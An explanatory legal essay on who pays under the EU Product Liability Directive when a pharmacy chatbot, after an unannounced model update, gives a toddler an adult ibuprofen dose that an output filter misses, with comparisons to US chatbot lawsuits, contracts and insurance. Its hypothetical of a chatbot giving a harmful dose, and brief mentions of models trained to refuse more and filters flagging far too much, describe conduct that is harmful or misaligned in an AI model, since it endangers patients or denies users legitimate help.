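Suppose the pharmacy launches its chatbot in an EU country in January 2027. In March the builder updates the model without telling its customers. A parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a three-year-old, and the new version gives an adult dose. The filter used to catch replies like this, but it misses this one because the new version words them differently. The child is hospitalised with kidney damage, and the family's losses come to €200,000.

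The pharmacy and the filter company changed nothing, and the builder never offered to advise parents about medicines. Under ordinary negligence law, the family would have to show that at least one of the three was careless.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the Product Liability Directive, removes that requirement. The family has to prove that the product was defective, the child was injured, and the defect caused the injury. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products put on the market or into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched that day under neither law. The EU corrected it in May 2026.) Older chatbots stay under the 1985 rules unless a software update substantially modifies them, which counts as a new launch.

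### Is a wrong dose a product defect?

Software is a product under the directive, even when customers use it over the internet. But the directive's recitals, the introductory explanations that help courts interpret it, exclude "information", such as the content of an e-book. The pharmacy could argue that the dose was information.

It could cite *Krone-Verlag*, a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. A health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader had a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the printed newspaper a defective product.

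The family would answer that the chatbot's software produced the dose, whereas a columnist wrote the horseradish advice. In the recitals, the European Union recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", and holds a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected, harmful behaviour. The family's reading seems better because the pharmacy's would exempt most of what a chatbot does from a law that expressly covers AI systems, but courts have not yet decided the question.

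A chatbot that counts as a product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and what its intended users need. Parents are surely entitled to expect that a pharmacy's chatbot won't recommend an adult dose for a toddler. If it did, a banner warning that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough, since a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

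It is harder to say whether the filter is defective. Among other factors, courts must consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. People expect a smoke alarm to detect nearly every fire, but even good filters miss some harmful replies, so one miss doesn't prove a defect. A filter advertised as blocking unsafe medical advice would be more likely to be found defective for missing a wrong dose than a general filter like Llama Guard 3, which has no category for wrong doses.

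Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with the filter. Developers routinely update hosted models, so a company that sells output filters for them would struggle to argue that a change in writing style was unforeseeable.

### Who counts as a manufacturer?

A company is a manufacturer if it develops a product or puts its own name on it, and the pharmacy did both. The pharmacy is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed a supplier to connect. Components include software and online services as well as physical parts. A component's maker is liable too if the component made the whole product defective.

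| Company | Why the family can sue it | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy | It put its name on the chatbot and chose the components | The dose was information, not a product |
| Model builder | Its update introduced the wrong dose | The pharmacy built a medical service on a general model without involving a pharmacist |
| Filter company | It sold a component meant to stop harmful replies | The filter was as accurate as advertised, or the pharmacy set the threshold too high |

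The last two defences rely partly on a rule for component makers, who escape liability if they prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions its manufacturer gave them. The filter company could use this rule if the pharmacy had sent it replies without the customer's questions, so that the filter's input did not show that the patient was three.

If the builder is based outside the EU, the family can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A pharmacy that merely passed on another company's branded chatbot would be a distributor, liable only if the family could not identify an EU-based company to sue and the pharmacy failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

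The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. A pharmacy that used a volunteer's filter would be liable for the filter's defects, and the family could not claim from the volunteer under the directive. The exclusion is less certain for free software from companies, such as LLM Guard, which the commercial vendor Protect AI maintained. Meta's guard models raise the same question about their licence as they do under the AI Act. A company that charges for hosting an open-source filter is clearly engaged in a commercial activity.

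### A defect that arrives with an update

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. They lose this defence if the defect came from a software update, a connected digital service, or a lack of updates needed for safety, and this was within their control.

The builder made the update, so it can't use the defence. The pharmacy probably can't either, because "control" includes consenting to updates from a supplier. If the pharmacy accepted terms that let the builder change the model, it arguably consented to an update it didn't know about. The recitals give the example of a television sold with another company's video app. If the app becomes defective later, the television's manufacturer is still liable.

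Under the directive, a dispute over notice like the one about Tessa would affect only how the companies split the compensation, not what an injured user could claim.

The filter company could argue that its filter suited the model on sale in January and became inadequate only in March. But if the company can still send updates, the filter remains under its control, and a missing safety update could make it liable. The extent of this liability is unclear. The recitals discuss missing updates mainly as a cybersecurity problem, and they state that the directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates. A court might hesitate to blame the filter company for failing to adapt within days to another company's unannounced change.

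Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was in their control. This is unlikely to help here. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew, and a regression set with a few questions about children's doses could have exposed the problem.

### What the family must prove

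The family has a screenshot of the dose but doesn't know which model version wrote it, what score the filter gave it, or what threshold the pharmacy set. Once the family shows its claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence and, if necessary, to present it understandably. This could include the pharmacy's test results and version records. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm update, warns that it could also include advice from a company's in-house lawyers, which many EU countries don't protect from disclosure in court.

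A court must presume that a product is defective if

- the company fails to disclose the evidence,
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, like a glass bottle that explodes.

Recommending an adult dose for a toddler might count as an obvious malfunction of the chatbot. It would be harder to argue that the filter malfunctioned, since a filter that misses one reply may be working as well as usual. If the chatbot were a high-risk system that lacked the logs the law requires, the second presumption could apply.

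Courts also presume that a defect caused the injury when that kind of defect typically leads to that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The companies can try to rebut all these presumptions, for instance by proving that the child's kidneys were already damaged.

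### What the family can recover

The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive could cover an eating disorder relapse caused by a chatbot's diet advice. National law determines whether compensation also covers pain and suffering.

Financial loss by itself is not covered, nor are privacy violations or discrimination, although other laws may apply to them. If the chatbot quoted the wrong price, or the filter company leaked a customer's medical questions, the customer would need a different legal basis for a claim. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

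If more than one company is liable, they are liable "jointly and severally", which means the family can collect the whole €200,000 from any one of them. Compensation can be lower if the injured person was partly at fault, so an adult who ignored the dose on the packet might lose part of a claim. Here the injured person is the child, and under the text, compensation can be reduced only for the fault of the child or of someone for whom the child is responsible. A parent's carelessness does not appear to fit either description.

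The family has three years to sue from when it knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and a company it can sue. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

### Which countries are ready?

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law by December 9, 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted only three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps, and five with no known progress (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain). Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia were the closest to finishing next.

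A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, the family would have to sue under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Compensation for the same injury could therefore be easier to win in Hungary than in Spain.

National versions also differ. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Swedish and Finnish drafts drop "excessive" from the test for difficulty of proof, which could make it easier for claimants to get help with proof. Finland also rejects the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The directive expressly allows countries to reject that defence, but it doesn't expressly allow them to change the difficulty test, so courts may have to decide whether the Swedish and Finnish wording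 is valid.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a wrong answer that caused only financial loss is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

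Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

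The decision does not bind other courts, and no supplier of a model or filter was involved. But its reasoning would readily apply to the pharmacy, because a customer who asks a question on the pharmacy's website can't be expected to know that another company's model wrote the answer.

### American law

In the United States, the family would probably sue for both negligence and a defective product. To prove negligence, it would have to show that a company owed the child a duty of care and caused the injury by failing to meet it. The pharmacy looks vulnerable if it didn't retest its chatbot regularly or if it let the chatbot give children's doses without a pharmacist. The builder would argue that it couldn't have foreseen this use. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI similarly argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according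 to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker for a question about ibuprofen than for a stranger's crime, because people commonly ask chatbots such questions.

A family that brings a product liability claim has to convince the court that software is a product and that the supplier of a component can be liable for harm caused by the whole product. A federal court in Florida addressed both questions in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI, its founders and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue.

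Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, notes that Conway rejected the argument that software can never be a product. Moen explains that Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. An American lawyer for the ibuprofen family might therefore focus more on the failed filter, which resembles a missing age check, than on the wrong dose, which a court might see as expression.

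Conway also allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component maker to proceed. Under Florida law, a component's maker can be liable if the component itself is defective and causes the harm, or if the maker takes a substantial part in building it into a product that becomes defective as a result. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and supplied computing services fitted to Character's needs. Conway reasoned that Google would not have been a component supplier if Character had merely used similar technology that Google had published. A Google spokesperson told Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*) that the company did not create the app "or any component part of it".

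By this reasoning, a builder that sells the same API to everyone is less exposed to liability than Google allegedly was, unless the model itself is defective. A filter company that helped the pharmacy write its rules and choose its threshold would be more exposed than one that only offered its filter for download.

The ruling has limited force, because at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's case ended for good on October 15, 2026, without a trial. Families have other suits pending against OpenAI in San Francisco. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) presents them as a test of whether the law can hold the developer responsible. A Florida pastor's suit may be the closest to the pharmacy example. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT's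 medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. All these suits are against the chatbot's developer, and no court appears to have decided whether an outside filter company is liable for a harmful reply its filter missed.

### How contracts move the loss

Software contracts often supply the product "as is" and cap the supplier's liability, commonly at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. These terms bind the pharmacy, which accepted them, but not the child. The directive also bars a company from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract, so the pharmacy could not avoid the claim through its chatbot's terms of use.

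The companies have much more freedom to divide liability among themselves. Suppose the pharmacy pays the family €200,000 and then seeks contributions from the builder and the filter company. A court assigns 50% of the blame to the builder, 20% to the filter company and 30% to the pharmacy, but the pharmacy's contracts cap the builder's liability at €40,000 and the filter company's at €15,000.

| Company | Share by blame | Share if the caps hold | Share if the pharmacy has also waived its claim against the filter company |
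|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | €100,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Filter company | €40,000 | €15,000 | €0 |
| Pharmacy | €60,000 | €145,000 | €160,000 |

The directive expressly permits the waiver in the last column if the filter company is a small enterprise, which in EU law means fewer than 50 staff and limited revenue or assets. The directive leaves claims against larger suppliers to national law, so whether the caps are enforceable would depend on the country. If the family sued the filter company directly, the company would have to pay the full amount despite any cap or waiver, and then try to recover some of it from the others.

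Some suppliers offer an indemnity, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs and damages, but attach conditions. For example, Microsoft's copyright commitment for Azure OpenAI requires customers to use certain filters and other safeguards. A deployer that replaced Microsoft's filter with a third-party one could lose this protection. The commitment covers only copyright claims, so it would not cover a claim over an injured child.

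A company can also try to use its terms to make customers bear purely financial losses. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan does this for losses caused by its AI agent. The directive's ban on such terms doesn't apply because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, but other consumer laws might still restrict such terms.

### Exaggerated claims and insurance

A deployer that relied on a false accuracy figure may have a claim against the filter company for misrepresentation, and regulators can act even if nobody was injured. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent tests on general text, it was right 53% of the time. The agency said the model had learned to classify only academic writing well. Guard models share this weakness, so a filter company that advertises one score from a public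 test takes a similar risk.

In 2024 Pieces Technologies, which supplies AI to hospitals, settled with the Texas attorney general over its claim that its product made fewer than one severe error per 100,000. The state thought the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. States have since pursued bigger companies. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice.

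The pharmacy needs to check whether its insurance covers the family's claim. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. Some specialist insurers sell policies that cover AI failures. Armilla, which sells cover backed by Lloyd's of London underwriters, first assesses a model and can pay if its performance later falls well below the assessed level. A deployer would need test records from before and after an update to prove such a fall. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product, cyber and technology policies against the new directive, including how they treat psychological injury and lost data.

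Insurance also matters to victims, because a liable company may have no money. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after what *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) calls "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It is trying to sell the business and will close the service if it can't find a suitable buyer. Anyone with a new claim against it would have to wait with its other creditors to be paid. The directive allows but doesn't require EU countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers.

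### Who should pay?

The best argument for holding the deployer liable is that it decides what the chatbot is for. The pharmacy knew that parents would ask about doses, and it could have sent every question about a child under six to a pharmacist, which would have prevented the injury whatever the model or filter did. But the pharmacy had no way to refuse the update or learn of it beforehand. If deployers bear the whole loss, builders have little financial reason to warn them.

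The builder knows when its model will change and could easily warn its customers by email. It can also test a new version once for thousands of deployers, which is less work than having each of them discover the same fault. But it doesn't know every customer's threshold or purpose. A builder that had to pay for every bad answer might ban medical uses or train its models to refuse more, and users of the trauma app have already experienced such refusals.

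The filter company sold protection against this kind of reply, and it is in a better position than its customers to know what its filter misses. Because deployers rarely notice misses, a careless filter company can undercut a careful one for years. Liability would make carelessness more expensive. But if the pharmacy pays €30,000 a year for the filter, this one claim would cost the filter company nearly seven years of the pharmacy's fees. Small filter companies might leave the market, or protect themselves by making their filters flag far too much.

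Joint liability is the fairest rule for the family, who can't be expected to work out which of three companies failed, and it protects them if one goes bankrupt. Its weakness is in how the companies then divide the bill. In the example above, the caps raise the pharmacy's share from €60,000 to €145,000, though it did nothing different. The final split depends on the companies' bargaining power when they negotiated, and the builder keeps most of what it saved by not sending a notice.

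A better division of liability would depend on what each company knew and could control. The builder should pay most if it updated the model without notice. If the builder gave two months' notice and the pharmacy skipped its tests, the pharmacy should pay most. The filter company's share should grow if its filter performed worse than advertised even on the old model. Lawmakers could move toward this division by making liability caps unenforceable when they protect large suppliers from the cost of unannounced changes, while keeping the directive's exception for small suppliers.

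EU politicians are arguing about a broader reform. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new legislation. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, compared AI to a phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay if it explodes. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

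Neither argument fits the ibuprofen case well. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies but gives an injured child no right to compensation, and the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like the phone charger when someone is hurt. A new law would make more difference to people who lose money or suffer discrimination because of an AI system, since they still usually have to prove that a particular company was at fault. That is difficult when three companies share the work. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discusses the problem of assigning responsibility along the supply chain in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).
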